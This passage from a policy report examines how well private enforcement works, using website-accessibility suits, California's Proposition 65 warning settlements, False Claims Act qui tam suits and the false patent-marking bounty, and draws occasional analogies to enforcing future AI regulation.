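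Lainey Feingold, a lawyer who has worked on digital accessibility for thirty years, is ambivalent about the case. In *5.15 Million Dollar Settlement in California Web Accessibility Class Action* (Law Office of Lainey Feingold, 2025), she attributes the high fees to the company's decision to fight for five years. But she also argues that too many lawyers now care more about fees than lasting access, and that fear of large settlements may lead companies to pay instead of fixing their sites.

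Repeat suits suggest that many settlements leave barriers in place. UsableNet found that 1,427 of the federal suits in 2025, or 45%, were against companies that plaintiffs had sued before. Accessibility.com put the share at 48% for 2024. Some of these companies may have repaired their sites and broken them again in a redesign, or been partway through repairs when sued again. But a settlement with one customer doesn't bind the next, so a company that pays and changes nothing can expect another complaint. That risk gives it some reason to make repairs, but less than an official safe harbor would, because even a much-improved site usually still has faults a scanner can find.

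Many companies have looked for something cheaper, such as an *overlay* or *widget*, which is software that a company adds to its site with a line or two of code. It usually offers visitors a menu of display settings and tries to correct faults automatically as the page loads. In January 2025, the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, filed a complaint against one seller, accessiBe. According to the complaint, which Fredrikson quotes, accessiBe advertised compliance with the ADA and WCAG within 48 hours for $490 a year. The FTC alleged that the product failed to make basic parts of some sites accessible, including menus, headings and images, and that accessiBe passed off paid reviews as independent opinions. The final order required the company to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has evidence.

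Overlays don't seem to prevent lawsuits either. UsableNet's monthly figures for 2025 add up to 1,416 suits against companies that already used an overlay, about twice the number it reported for 2023. UsableNet sells competing services, but Feingold also says overlays harm disabled users and don't protect companies from lawsuits. The Fashion Nova claims site had an overlay when Feingold revisited it after the Justice Department's objection.

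### Did websites become more accessible?

WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, has scanned the home pages of the top million websites every year since 2019. The table shows WebAIM's results, as compiled by Ott (2026), alongside Seyfarth's lawsuit counts.

| Year | Federal website suits | Home pages with detectable WCAG failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 814 | No survey |
| 2018 | 2,258 | No survey |
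| 2019 | 2,256 | 97.8% |
| 2020 | 2,523 | 98.1% |
| 2021 | 2,895 | 97.4% |
| 2022 | 3,255 | 96.8% |
| 2023 | 2,794 | 96.3% |
| 2024 | 2,452 | 95.9% |
| 2025 | 3,117 | 94.8% |
| 2026 | No full-year count | 95.9% |

After seven years and more than 19,000 federal suits, the share of failing pages had fallen by less than two percentage points. The average number of errors per page improved only slightly more, from 59.6 (WebAIM 2019) to 51 (WebAIM 2025), and then rose to 56.1 (WebAIM, *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, 2026).

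Part of the reason is that pages have grown. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (2026) reports that the average home page had 782 elements (pieces of text, images, buttons and so on) in 2019 and 1,437 in 2026. The share of elements with an error therefore fell by about half, from 7.6% to 3.9%. WebAIM warns against reading too much into this measure, because developers can lower it by adding invisible containers. A longer page also does little to help a blind customer who meets 56 barriers on it.

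Automated scans also miss most problems. In 2019 WebAIM estimated that software can detect only about 25% of possible WCAG failures. It can detect that a photograph has no description, but it may miss a description that is wrong. It may also pass a checkout that looks correct in the code but traps anyone who can't use a mouse. Lawyers who choose cases by scanning would tend to miss the same problems. Still, the violations that scans make easy to prove are often serious. WebAIM counts only errors likely to have a notable effect on users, and 48% of home pages in 2025 had form boxes without proper labels. A missing label can stop a blind customer from buying anything.

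The survey is too coarse to measure the lawsuits' effect. Even if every suit since 2019 had led a different company in the sample to fix its home page completely, the failure rate would have dropped by only about two percentage points. Many of the million sites are foreign, and some American ones belong to organizations that Title III doesn't cover. If the suits had strongly deterred violations by companies that nobody had sued, the totals might show it, but there is little sign of that. Still, the web might have become less accessible without the suits, since developers kept building more complicated pages.

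Comparisons within the survey don't settle whether lawsuits reduce errors. English-language pages averaged 39.8 errors in 2025, well below the overall average, as one would expect if American lawsuits helped. But shopping pages averaged 71.2, about 40% above the overall average, although online retailers receive most of the suits. Plaintiffs may choose shops because their sites are worse, and shops may have more errors because their pages hold more products.

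As with polluting plants, a better test would compare sued websites with similar ones that nobody sued. One small study did this with archived pages from America Online, Southwest Airlines, Priceline, the jewelry chain Claire's and Atlanta's transit authority. The researchers compared each organization with a similar one that had not been sued and with a random group of websites. They found evidence of improvement at Southwest, Priceline and the transit authority, and weaker evidence at the other two. Southwest had won its case in 2002, so a suit may have prompted repairs even without a court order or settlement. But all five organizations were well known and were sued before template complaints became common, so the study is weak evidence about small shops that settle early today. There seems to be no comparable study of the recent mass filings.

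### Target and the case for private suits

A suit against the retailer Target shows what a well-funded plaintiff can achieve. The National Federation of the Blind, a membership organization, sued in 2006 because customers who used screen readers could not shop on Target's website. The judge ruled that the ADA could apply to a website connected to physical stores, which encouraged later plaintiffs. In the 2008 settlement, Target agreed to make its site accessible, set up a $6 million fund for blind Californians and let the federation test the site for three years. The plaintiffs' lawyers later received about $3.7 million.

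The fees were large here too, but the settlement gave the job of inspecting the site to the people who needed it to work. In an automated test years later, *Accessibility challenges of e-commerce websites* placed Target among the ten most accessible online shops it examined. Walmart, Macy's and IKEA were also in that group, so Target's ranking can't be credited entirely to the lawsuit.

Disability advocates argue that without private suits there would be almost no enforcement. The Justice Department can investigate and sue businesses, but JD Supra's *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Numbers Rebound to 8,800 in 2024* (2025) notes that it rarely had to file suit even under Democratic administrations. The department has often settled without a trial, and in the Fashion Nova filing it cited some of its own settlements as models with stronger monitoring provisions. Those settlements suggest that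 a public agency can get better fixes from each case. They don't show that it could handle thousands of inaccessible websites, and Jenkins and colleagues describe the department as less active on websites under the current administration.

The right to sue can also help people who never file a complaint. Feingold often uses *structured negotiation*, in which disabled people and a company work out repairs without going to court. Feingold credits the legal remedies with helping to make these negotiations possible, since a company that refuses to talk may face a lawsuit. The filing counts don't include any repairs that result.

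## Warnings and settlements: California's Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65 gives companies an official list of chemicals and a state-approved warning that they can copy onto a label, whereas companies sued over their websites have no official standard to cite. Nearly two-thirds of California voters approved the law in 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to give a "clear and reasonable" warning before they knowingly expose anyone to a chemical that the state has listed as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The list covers more than 850 chemicals, and the warnings appear on products, store shelves, parking garages and apartment buildings.

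Complying with Proposition 65 often costs no more than printing a label, yet private enforcers sent more than 5,000 notices of violation in both 2024 and 2025. Their record is some evidence of whether private suits over missing disclosures reduce the danger or only produce more disclosures.

### Why warning cases are easy to bring

The plaintiff has to show that a business exposed people to a listed chemical without a warning, but not that the exposure was dangerous. A business that thinks the amount is too small to require a warning must prove it.

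The thresholds for requiring a warning are low. *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) explains that a carcinogen requires a warning above the level that would cause one extra cancer among 100,000 people exposed to it for life. For chemicals that harm reproduction, the threshold is a thousandth of the dose at which scientists observe no effect. The state has published more than 300 of these levels. For other chemicals, the two sides' experts may have to argue over the level in court.

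If a plaintiff buys a jar of spice and a laboratory finds lead in it, she has most of her case. The company must then work out how much lead people get from the spice per day, based on how much they eat and how often. The rice company Gulf Pacific did this successfully. A judge accepted its use of national diet data and ruled in 2024 that its rice needed no warning. But the plaintiff had sued in 2014, and few companies would spend ten years defending such a case. The plaintiff then appealed the ruling.

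The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complains in *Proposition 65* (2025) that the law treats defendants as "guilty until proven innocent". Defenders of such rules usually argue that a manufacturer knows its ingredients and suppliers far better than a customer does. If plaintiffs had to prove the risk, companies would also benefit from not studying their chemicals.

As under the Clean Water Act, the plaintiff must give 60 days' notice and can't sue if a public prosecutor is already pursuing the case diligently. The notice goes to the company, the attorney general and local prosecutors. It must include a *certificate of merit*, a signed statement that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the facts and that the case is reasonable. The attorney general receives the supporting evidence but must keep it confidential, so the company may not see the laboratory results at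 this stage. Bills to give companies more of this information failed in 2022 and 2024.

If the attorney general's office finds no merit in the case, it must say so in a letter to both sides, but the letter doesn't block the suit. According to the statute's text in CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026), a judge can later declare the case frivolous if there was no exposure and the plaintiff had no credible factual basis for believing there was one. The certificate can discourage suits over invented exposures, but it does little to discourage suits over real exposures that are too small to matter.

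A company that loses faces a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The attorney general argues that each person's exposure can count as a violation, so a thousand unlabeled jars could in theory cost $2.5 million. Judges setting the penalty must consider factors including the seriousness of the violation, the company's good faith and the deterrent effect. The plaintiff gets a quarter of the penalty, and the rest goes to the state office that runs the program. She can also recover lawyers' fees under California's general fee statute. She doesn't need to have suffered any injury herself to sue.

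### Mostly fees, not bounties

*Prop 65 Year-End Highlights* (Roybal, McPherson and colleagues) reports a record 5,398 notices in the attorney general's database for 2024, up from 4,142 in 2023. *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (Wagner, Lizano and Fortelka, 2026) reports more than 5,000 for 2025, and Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) reports over 2,600 more by July 2026. These counts come from lawyers who advise businesses, but anyone can check them against the public database.

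Settlements are harder to track because the California Attorney General's index, *Proposition 65 Settlements by Year*, includes no annual summary after 2019. The 2024 figures below come from CalChamber, which cites the attorney general's data.

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlements | 582 | 829 | More than 1,300 |
| Total paid | $26.2 million | $35.2 million | $101.5 million |
| Average settlement | $45,000 | $42,000 | About $78,000 |
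| Lawyers' fees and costs | 68% | 77.5% | No published split |
| Civil penalties | 19% | 17.1% | No published split |
| Payments in place of penalties | 13% | 5.4% | No published split |

The 2024 total was about twice the 2023 total. CalChamber doesn't explain the increase, and a few very large settlements could account for much of it.

The plaintiffs, whom critics call bounty hunters, receive far more from fees and costs than from their share of penalties. The attorney general's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018* lists about $6 million in penalties, and the plaintiffs' quarter of that would be about $1.5 million. Fees and costs that year came to $27.3 million, 18 times as much.

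The split between penalties and fees gives both sides a reason to favor fees. Suppose a company agrees to pay $40,000. If the whole sum is a penalty, the plaintiff's side keeps $10,000 and the state gets $30,000. If $36,000 is fees and the rest is a penalty, the plaintiff's side keeps $37,000 and the state gets $3,000. The company pays the same either way.

Some settlements also pay the plaintiff's organization directly. In a settlement that the attorney general's office posted as part of *60 Day Notice 2024-02224*, the Consumer Advocacy Group promised to spend 80% of such a payment on investigations, product tests and experts, including for future cases. Critics say these payments divert penalty money from the state. The payments can also fund the work of finding violations, which private enforcement depends on.

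### A few plaintiffs bring most of the cases

About 40 private enforcers sent all the notices in 2024. In 2018, clients of the law firm Brodsky & Smith, clients of the Chanler Group, and Ecological Alliance accounted for 408 of the 829 settlements but 23% of the money. The Center for Environmental Health, the Consumer Advocacy Group and the Environmental Research Center reached 134 settlements and collected 46% of the money. The Center for Environmental Health averaged about $130,000 per settlement, compared with about $13,500 for Ecological Alliance.

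The high-volume cases resemble the small settlements expected from the fee arithmetic. Settlements for each of Brodsky & Smith's five busiest plaintiffs averaged between $17,000 and $22,000, and 92% of the firm's settlement money went to fees and costs. But averages can hide differences between cases, and the attorney general's office warns that its summary leaves out what companies agreed to change. A $20,000 settlement would be well worth the money if it removed lead from a children's toy.

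Notices also tend to come in waves. *CA Proposition 65* (2025), a summary by the testing company Bureau Veritas, reports that a third of the notices in the third quarter of 2025 concerned bisphenol S (BPS) in receipt paper and stickers. Two enforcers have sued hundreds of companies over BPS. The state listed aflatoxins, poisons produced by mold on food, in the 1980s, but nobody sent a notice about them until August 2025. Enforcers then sent about 60 in the first half of 2026. The danger probably didn't change so suddenly. Once one enforcer has a test and a complaint that work, reusing them takes little extra work.

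Still, many of the notices concern a serious poison. Lead accounted for 716 in that same quarter, mostly in food and supplements.

### Settlements under review

Plaintiffs must report every settlement to the attorney general, but a judge reviews a settlement only if the plaintiff has filed suit. The judge must find that any warning complies with the law and that the fees and penalty are reasonable. The attorney general can object, but judges don't always agree. The California Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026), a bill analysis, acknowledges that some settlements have produced neither a warning nor less exposure, and gives examples of the attorney general's objections:

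- In 2012 the attorney general objected that warnings about benzene from propane tanks would never reach consumers. The court approved the settlements.
- In 2014 a judge said in a tentative ruling that the fees "appear to be excessive", but then approved them.
- In 2024 the attorney general objected that a settlement with Bumble Bee, a seafood company, let mercury exposure rise without a warning. The court approved it.

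The attorney general had more success in two 2024 cases brought by a plaintiff named Epps. In the case against Walmart, Epps's lawyers wanted $200,000 for a matter that went from notice to signed settlement in under four months. They had sent more than 300 similar notices about lead since 2020 and collected at least $7 million in fees and costs. The judge refused to approve the settlement. In the case against Amazon, the parties had to renegotiate the fees, which delayed the rest of the settlement.

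The legislature addressed that delay in 2026 by passing AB 2577, which the attorney general sponsored. If the fees are the only problem, the bill lets a judge approve the rest of a settlement immediately and decide the fees later. The judge must also find that the settlement is in the public interest and provides a public benefit. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 0, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no opposition by the time of its hearing, according to the committee's analysis, *AB 2577* (2026). Because it is not an urgency bill, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the schedule in CalChamber (2026).

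### Do people use the warnings?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that laws like this help the people who receive the information. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that a disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read it, understand it and act on it, and that this rarely happens. People see so many notices in a day that they sensibly ignore most of them, even short ones. Lawmakers keep requiring more disclosures because they look cheap and provoke little opposition.

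For thirty years the usual Proposition 65 warning stated that a product or building contained chemicals known to cause cancer, but it didn't have to name one or say how much of it a person might absorb. A driver entering a garage therefore could not tell whether the risk was serious or trivial. Since 2018 the standard warning has had to name at least one chemical and link to a state website. In 2025 California extended the naming requirement to the short version that many companies prefer, but they may keep using the old short version on consumer products through 2027.

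Proposition 65 encourages companies to warn too much, because leaving out a required warning risks a suit and adding an unnecessary one usually carries no risk. Defense lawyers advise clients to copy the state's wording exactly, because enforcers challenge anything else. The state has sometimes intervened, as it did in 2019 by exempting coffee after widespread mockery of a proposed cancer warning. Federal courts have blocked other warnings on free-speech grounds, including those for glyphosate and for acrylamide in food.

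There is little direct evidence of how people respond to the warnings. Polsky and Schwarzman cite work by Wesley Magat and colleagues from 1988 that questioned the value of hazard warnings because people can process only so much information. They also quote Edward Weil, who used to enforce the law for the state. Weil concedes that hardly anyone heeds a general sign on an office door, but says people pay close attention to warnings about lead in children's jewelry and to warnings on food and cosmetics. This is one experienced lawyer's impression, but it is plausible, because a shopper can choose another necklace more easily than an office worker can choose another office.

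### Products that changed

Polsky and Schwarzman argue that the warnings mainly influence companies, and that the law's drafters intended this. A company that doesn't want to put the word "cancer" on its product can remove the chemical instead. They also describe effects beyond the lawsuits. Retailers use the state's list of chemicals to get information about ingredients from suppliers, and many companies add those chemicals to their own lists of banned ingredients. Suits over metals in jewelry helped bring about laws that restrict those metals directly.

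Proposition 65 enforcement helped reduce lead in faucets, hair dye and calcium supplements. A 1991 study credited Proposition 65 suits with a significant role in a 66% fall in California's emissions of ethylene oxide, a carcinogen, between 1987 and 1991. In 2011, port operators in Los Angeles and Long Beach agreed to electrify cranes and other equipment to cut diesel exhaust. Some of the largest gains, including the port settlement, came from public prosecutors, so not all of them are evidence in favor of private suits.

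The article also calls itself "inherently and intentionally lopsided". It collects successes without estimating how common they are or what they cost. Polsky used to bring Proposition 65 cases for the state. A handbook on the law puts businesses' total compliance cost at perhaps $1 billion but gives no source.

The Environmental Defense Fund compared emissions in California with those in the whole country from 1986 to 1996. Emissions of chemicals on the Proposition 65 list fell considerably more in California than nationally, while other reported chemicals did not show the same gap. Polsky and Schwarzman call this "proof positive" that the law deters companies. That is too strong, because California may have regulated the listed chemicals more strictly in other ways. But the difference between listed and unlisted chemicals makes a general decline in California's industry a less likely explanation.

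Later evidence comes from companies themselves. A 2025 study by Ohayon, Polsky and Schwarzman examined why companies move away from listed chemicals. Scientific American's *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They're Quietly Dropping Them* reports that companies act to avoid the labels, sometimes before a product reaches the shelves, and that this also protects people outside California. Kristin Knox of the Silent Spring Institute, which studies links between chemicals and breast cancer, says that companies the researchers interviewed had reformulated everything they sold, not only what they sold in California (Environmental Health News, *Stricter toxic chemical rules reduce Californians' exposures*). Interviews like these are good evidence of how companies decide to reformulate but poor evidence of how often they do, since companies proud of their decisions may be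 more willing to talk.

### Chemicals in people's bodies

Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for the effects of Proposition 65 in blood and urine samples that a federal health survey collected from about 5,000 people a year between 1999 and 2016. They studied 37 chemicals. California had listed 11 of these before this period, 11 during it and four afterward. The other 11 were unlisted but closely related to listed ones. Where they had samples from before and after a listing, they compared the change among Californians with the change among other Americans.

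Californians generally had lower chemical levels than other Americans. Levels of most chemicals fell across the country, whether or not California had listed them. If Proposition 65 were the main cause, levels of listed chemicals should have fallen faster than levels of unlisted ones. Federal rules, other states' laws, bad publicity and changes in smoking could all have contributed. The survey also tends to cover chemicals that already worry health officials, and companies may stop using those even without a California warning.

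Comparing California with other states doesn't reliably show the law's effect either. If companies reformulate their products nationwide, people in Ohio benefit as much as people in California, and the comparison misses that benefit. Californians may also have lower levels for other reasons, such as their diet, their smoking habits or the state's other environmental laws. The survey visits only 15 places a year and wasn't designed to compare states.

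In the study's clearest result, the median level of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics and can linings, fell 15% after California listed it in 2013. Over the same period, the level of BPS, a closely related chemical that California had not listed, rose 20%. Manufacturers appear to have replaced BPA with BPS, although shoppers had been looking for "BPA-free" bottles well before 2013 and the BPS data cover only the last four years.

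California later listed BPS too, and enforcers could seek penalties over it from the end of 2024, which led to the wave of suits over receipt paper. The suits came more than a decade after the BPA listing, and some of the defendants had probably switched to BPS to replace BPA. The state is now considering listing a class of bisphenols, which would make such substitutions harder.

The Knox study is careful work, but the Silent Spring Institute's announcement, *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.*, discloses that the study's funding included money Proposition 65 litigants had sent to the institute in place of penalties. The researchers still published the results least favorable to the law, including the rise in BPS.

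### Removing the hazard or adding a sticker

The two bodies of evidence are easier to reconcile after comparing what each option costs a company. Suppose a snack maker sells a million bags a year at a profit of 50 cents each, and its product contains too much lead. A warning label costs one cent a bag, or $10,000, and drives away 3% of customers, which costs another $15,000, for a total of $25,000. The company will remove the lead if a cleaner ingredient adds two cents a bag, or $20,000, but will print the label if the ingredient adds three cents, or $30,000.

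Now suppose that shoppers have seen so many warnings that they no longer react. The label then costs the company only $10,000, so it will keep the lead even if it could remove it for $20,000. Over-warning therefore weakens the pressure on companies to change their products. Polsky and Schwarzman reply that warnings are still on only a small fraction of the goods in a typical store, which may be why companies still want to avoid them.

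For some exposures, businesses have an easy choice between posting a warning and removing the chemical. A parking garage owner can't remove the exhaust from customers' cars, and a sign costs almost nothing and turns few drivers away, so a lawsuit over a missing sign ends with the owner posting one. A lawsuit over a chatbot's missing AI notice would end in much the same way, with the company adding the notice, because it can't change the fact that the chatbot is an AI.

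A settlement can rule out the cheap option of a warning by limiting what the product may contain. Bureau Veritas' *California Proposition 65 Settlements* (2026) summarizes settlements from the second quarter of 2026. One set a limit for fluorine, a sign of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, in paper and plant-based food packaging, and required further tests above that limit. Another limited the lead in iced tea to 0.5 micrograms a day and the mercury to 0.3, but let the company use a warning instead. Only a settlement without the warning option guarantees a change in what people consume, and only if someone checks that the company complies.

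The plaintiff's lawyer has little financial reason to insist on a limit on the chemical, because a settlement that requires only a warning label can pay the same fee. Advocacy groups may hold out for a limit because they care about the chemical. AB 2577 won't change this much, because a judge will presume that a settlement benefits the public whether it reduces exposure or only adds a required warning that was missing.

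## Paying insiders: qui tam suits and whistleblower rewards

A Proposition 65 enforcer can buy a jar of spice and have a laboratory test it. Outsiders cannot check a hospital's bills this way, because a bill for a scan looks the same whether or not the hospital performed the scan. Usually only the staff know. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against Civil War profiteers, pays people with this kind of knowledge to bring it to the government. Whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework is similarly hidden from outsiders.

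### From a sealed complaint to a reward

Suppose a nurse discovers that her hospital has billed Medicare, the federal health program for older people, $4 million for scans it never performed. Her lawyer files a complaint *under seal*, so that neither the public nor the hospital can see it, and gives the government her evidence. The government then has 60 days to investigate, but judges can extend this period, and it often lasts for years.

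Government lawyers can take over the case (*intervene*), leave it to the nurse or ask the judge to dismiss it. If they intervene, her role becomes secondary. If they leave it to her, she can continue on the government's behalf, though the government may still join later if it has a good reason.

A hospital that loses the suit owes three times the government's loss, here $12 million, plus a penalty for each false bill. The nurse receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government took over the case, which is $1.8 million to $3 million of the $12 million. If the government declined to take over, she receives 25% to 30%, or $3 million to $3.6 million. The hospital also pays her lawyers' fees. Settlements are usually for less than triple the loss, which reduces the amount she receives.

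The nurse can sue even if she was not a victim of the fraud, as the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013) explains. She has standing in federal court because the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000) that the act in effect assigns relators part of the government's claim.

The government can end a case even if the relator objects. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported problems at the sites to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia fired her the same day. Jackson sued under the False Claims Act, alleging that Pfizer had given the FDA manipulated data. The government declined to take over the case but later stepped in to have it dismissed, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal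 agencies. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026, writing that "the claims remain the Government's to control" (Willett, 2026, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*).

Government lawyers can therefore stop suits that a relator would pursue only for the money. An administration could also use this power to stop a well-founded suit that embarrassed it.

### Why the act rewards hidden information

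In the earlier fee example, proving that a developer secretly ignores its framework cost $500,000. An employee who has seen the internal emails can greatly reduce that cost.

Several rules favor relators with inside knowledge. If the facts are already public through a news report or a federal audit, a judge will normally dismiss the suit unless the relator has independent knowledge that adds something important. The complaint must also describe the fraud in detail, which is hard for an outsider. Only the first relator to report a fraud can sue over it, so an employee who waits may lose the reward to a colleague.

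Courts also generally don't let relators represent themselves, so a relator needs a lawyer. That lawyer usually works for a share of the award and loses money on weak cases. The rule keeps out the kind of self-represented plaintiffs who now file many ADA suits with the help of chatbots.

The rules don't exclude everyone who relies on public records, though. According to the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*, relators filed 712 suits in fiscal year 2023 and 1,297 in fiscal 2025. Suits outside health care and defense accounted for most of the growth, rising from 324 to 798. Some of these relators are probably outsiders who search public records of pandemic loans for companies that didn't qualify.

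### Which violations count

Hospitals must follow thousands of rules, and a relator could argue that every bill falsely implies compliance with all of them. The Supreme Court limited this argument in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager on Massachusetts' Medicaid program, had died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents learned that only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed, although the clinic had billed Medicaid using codes that implied the staff were qualified.

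The Court held unanimously that a misleading bill like this can be fraud, but only if the omission was *material*, meaning that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. Judges look at what officials do when they learn of such a violation. It is probably material if they usually refuse to pay, and probably not if they knowingly keep paying. It isn't enough that the contract calls a rule a condition of payment, or that officials could have refused to pay.

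The justices gave the example of a health contract that requires American-made staplers. A clinic that used foreign staplers would break the contract, but the justices did not think this should make every bill fraudulent. A relator must also show that the company knew its claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, so an honest mistake isn't fraud.

The test probably excludes some serious violations too. An agency may keep paying for a drug because patients need it, or for an AI model because its staff depend on it, even though it objects to what the company did. Johnson & Johnson is appealing a judgment over its Janssen unit's marketing of two HIV drugs, arguing that nothing false affected the government's decision to pay. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Third Circuit Hears Oral Arguments in $1.6 Billion Johnson & Johnson Appeal*, two of the judges pointed out that materiality is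 a question for a jury. A company with a good materiality defense may therefore still face a trial.

### What the suits recover

Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act reached a record of almost $6.9 billion in fiscal 2025, the latest year with published figures, and $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits. The Justice Department joins only a minority of qui tam suits, but the ones it joins have produced most of the money.

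| | Cases the government joined or otherwise pursued | Cases it declined |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries, fiscal 2025 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion |
| Relators' awards, fiscal 2025 | $286 million | $44 million |
| Recoveries, fiscal 1987–2025 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Relators' awards, fiscal 1987–2025 | $8.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

The 2025 total includes money the government may never receive. Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that about $2.8 billion comes from three verdicts the defendants are appealing. The largest is the $1.64 billion judgment against Janssen, in a case the government declined to join. Relators receive their share only after the defendant pays, which helps explain why their awards in declined cases were so small that year. Before 2025, declined cases had produced 10% of all qui tam recoveries.

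A case can have merit even if the government declines to join it. In 2022, cases the government declined recovered more than those it joined, mainly because the drug company Biogen paid $900 million to settle a suit that a former employee had pursued alone. He had accused the company of paying kickbacks to doctors.

Since 1987, relators have filed about 18,000 suits and recovered an average of $3.3 million per suit, including those that recovered nothing. By comparison, the average Proposition 65 settlement in 2024 was about $78,000. These figures fit the prediction that tying rewards to the loss produces fewer and larger cases.

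The recovery still isn't always proportional to the loss. In the Janssen case, the judge ordered $360 million in triple damages and $1.28 billion in penalties for nearly 160,000 false claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). The damages imply a loss of $120 million. The penalties were only about $8,000 per claim, but they brought the judgment to almost 14 times that loss.

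### Do relators and the government choose good cases?

The gap between joined and declined cases could mean the department picks the strongest suits, or that defendants pay more when the government is against them. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, has tested this and other claims on many qui tam suits.

Engstrom found that the department's choices about which cases to join depend on its resources and on who the defendant is, though he mostly rejects the accusation that they are partisan or unrelated to merit. The department is less likely to join cases against Fortune 100 companies or leading defense contractors. Stanford Law School quotes his warning that judges shouldn't treat the department's decision whether to join as a verdict on a case's merits. If state attorneys general behaved similarly, they might leave cases against the largest AI developers to the relators,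 who would need a reward large enough to make fighting alone worthwhile.

Repeat relators are less of a nuisance than critics might expect. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom, 2012) found that they win less often than first-time relators but recover much more when they win. *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (Tushnet, 2012) highlights Engstrom's finding that business competitors, by contrast, often succeed but recover little, perhaps because they sue as part of a wider commercial dispute. AI developers compete fiercely and hire one another's staff, so a bounty open to competitors might attract similar cases.

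The cases may also change as a law gets older. Engstrom (2014) points out in *Private Enforcement's Pathways* that scholars had hardly studied how private enforcement develops over time or how it shapes legal duties. A legislature could therefore learn only a limited amount from the first few years of an AI bounty.

### Savings beyond the settlements

The best evidence that qui tam suits change behavior comes from Medicare. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) studied several successful whistleblower cases and estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements saved nearly $19 billion through deterrence.

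In *Whistleblowers, The False Claims Act, and the Behavior of Healthcare Providers*, Leder-Luis (2019) combined Justice Department records of whistleblower lawsuits with Medicare claims from 1999 to 2016. To estimate what Medicare would have spent without a suit, he used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of comparison series chosen to match the affected spending before the suit. If actual spending after the suit fell below that estimate, he counted the difference as savings.

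Leder-Luis's estimate covers changes in spending across the health system, including by providers that nobody had sued. The studies of website suits and Proposition 65 settlements have no comparably clear measure of deterrence. But he chose successful cases, so a typical qui tam suit probably saves much less. Lower spending could also mean that doctors became too cautious and withheld useful care. In one case, over spine surgery, he found that the changes in treatment modestly improved patients' health.

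### The patent-label bounty

Another qui tam law, on false patent markings, shows how badly a bounty can work when violations are easy to find. Companies print patent numbers on their products to warn off imitators. Since 1842, federal law has forbidden them to deceive the public by marking a product with a patent that doesn't cover it. Until 2011, anyone could sue over this. The modern version of the law set a fine of up to $500 per offense and gave half to the person who sued. Many judges treated a long run of identical labels as one offense, so a plaintiff could expect at most $250, and few people sued.

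This changed because of a dispute over stilts for construction workers. Forest Group sued a competitor, Bon Tool, for infringing its patent, and Bon Tool replied that the patent didn't cover Forest's own stilts, which were marked with the patent number. The trial judge agreed and found that Forest had ordered another batch with the false label after a court ruling should have made clear that the patent didn't cover them. She fined Forest $500 for a single offense.

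In *Forest Group v. Bon Tool* (December 2009), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that every mislabeled article was a separate offense. It expected judges to set much lower fines for cheap, mass-produced goods. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge fined Forest $180 for each of 38 stilts, or $6,840 in total.

The ruling made it worthwhile to look for patent labels on products that sell in the millions. The patent number is on the packaging, and anyone can look up when the patent expired. In 2010, patent lawyers and companies formed to bring such cases filed hundreds of suits, many over patents that had been valid when the manufacturer first printed the label.

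Raymond Stauffer, a patent lawyer, sued Brooks Brothers for marking bow ties with patents that had expired in the 1950s. The Federal Circuit held that he had standing because breaking the federal law injured the United States, and Congress had assigned the government's claim to whoever sued.

Another lawyer, Matthew Pequignot, sued Solo Cup over more than 21 billion cup lids. At $500 each, the maximum fine would have exceeded $10 trillion. Solo won because it hadn't intended to deceive anyone. Its lawyers had advised it to remove the expired patent numbers as it replaced worn-out molds, since replacing all the molds at once would have been expensive. But a smaller company with an equally good defense might have settled to avoid the cost of proving it.

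In March 2011 the Federal Circuit began requiring plaintiffs to allege specific facts suggesting an intent to deceive. That September, Congress passed the America Invents Act, which allows only the federal government to seek the fine and limits private plaintiffs to damages from a competitive injury. Leaving an expired patent number on a product the patent once covered is no longer a violation. Congress applied the changes to pending cases, which ended most of them.

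The False Claims Act also pays uninjured people to sue, but its rewards are based on a loss to the government, and officials investigate in secret before the defendant has to respond. The patent law multiplied a fine by the number of labels and gave the government no such period to investigate. An AI law that offered a bounty for each chatbot conversation that lacked a required notice would have the same flaw as the patent law.

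### The challenge under Article II

Defendants have also argued that qui tam suits violate Article II of the Constitution, since nobody appoints relators and the president can't fire them. Article II requires officers of the United States to take office through specified procedures (the Appointments Clause), vests executive power in the president (the Vesting Clause) and makes the president responsible for faithfully executing the law (the Take Care Clause). The Justice Department makes the same Article II argument against the NAACP's pollution suit over xAI's turbines.

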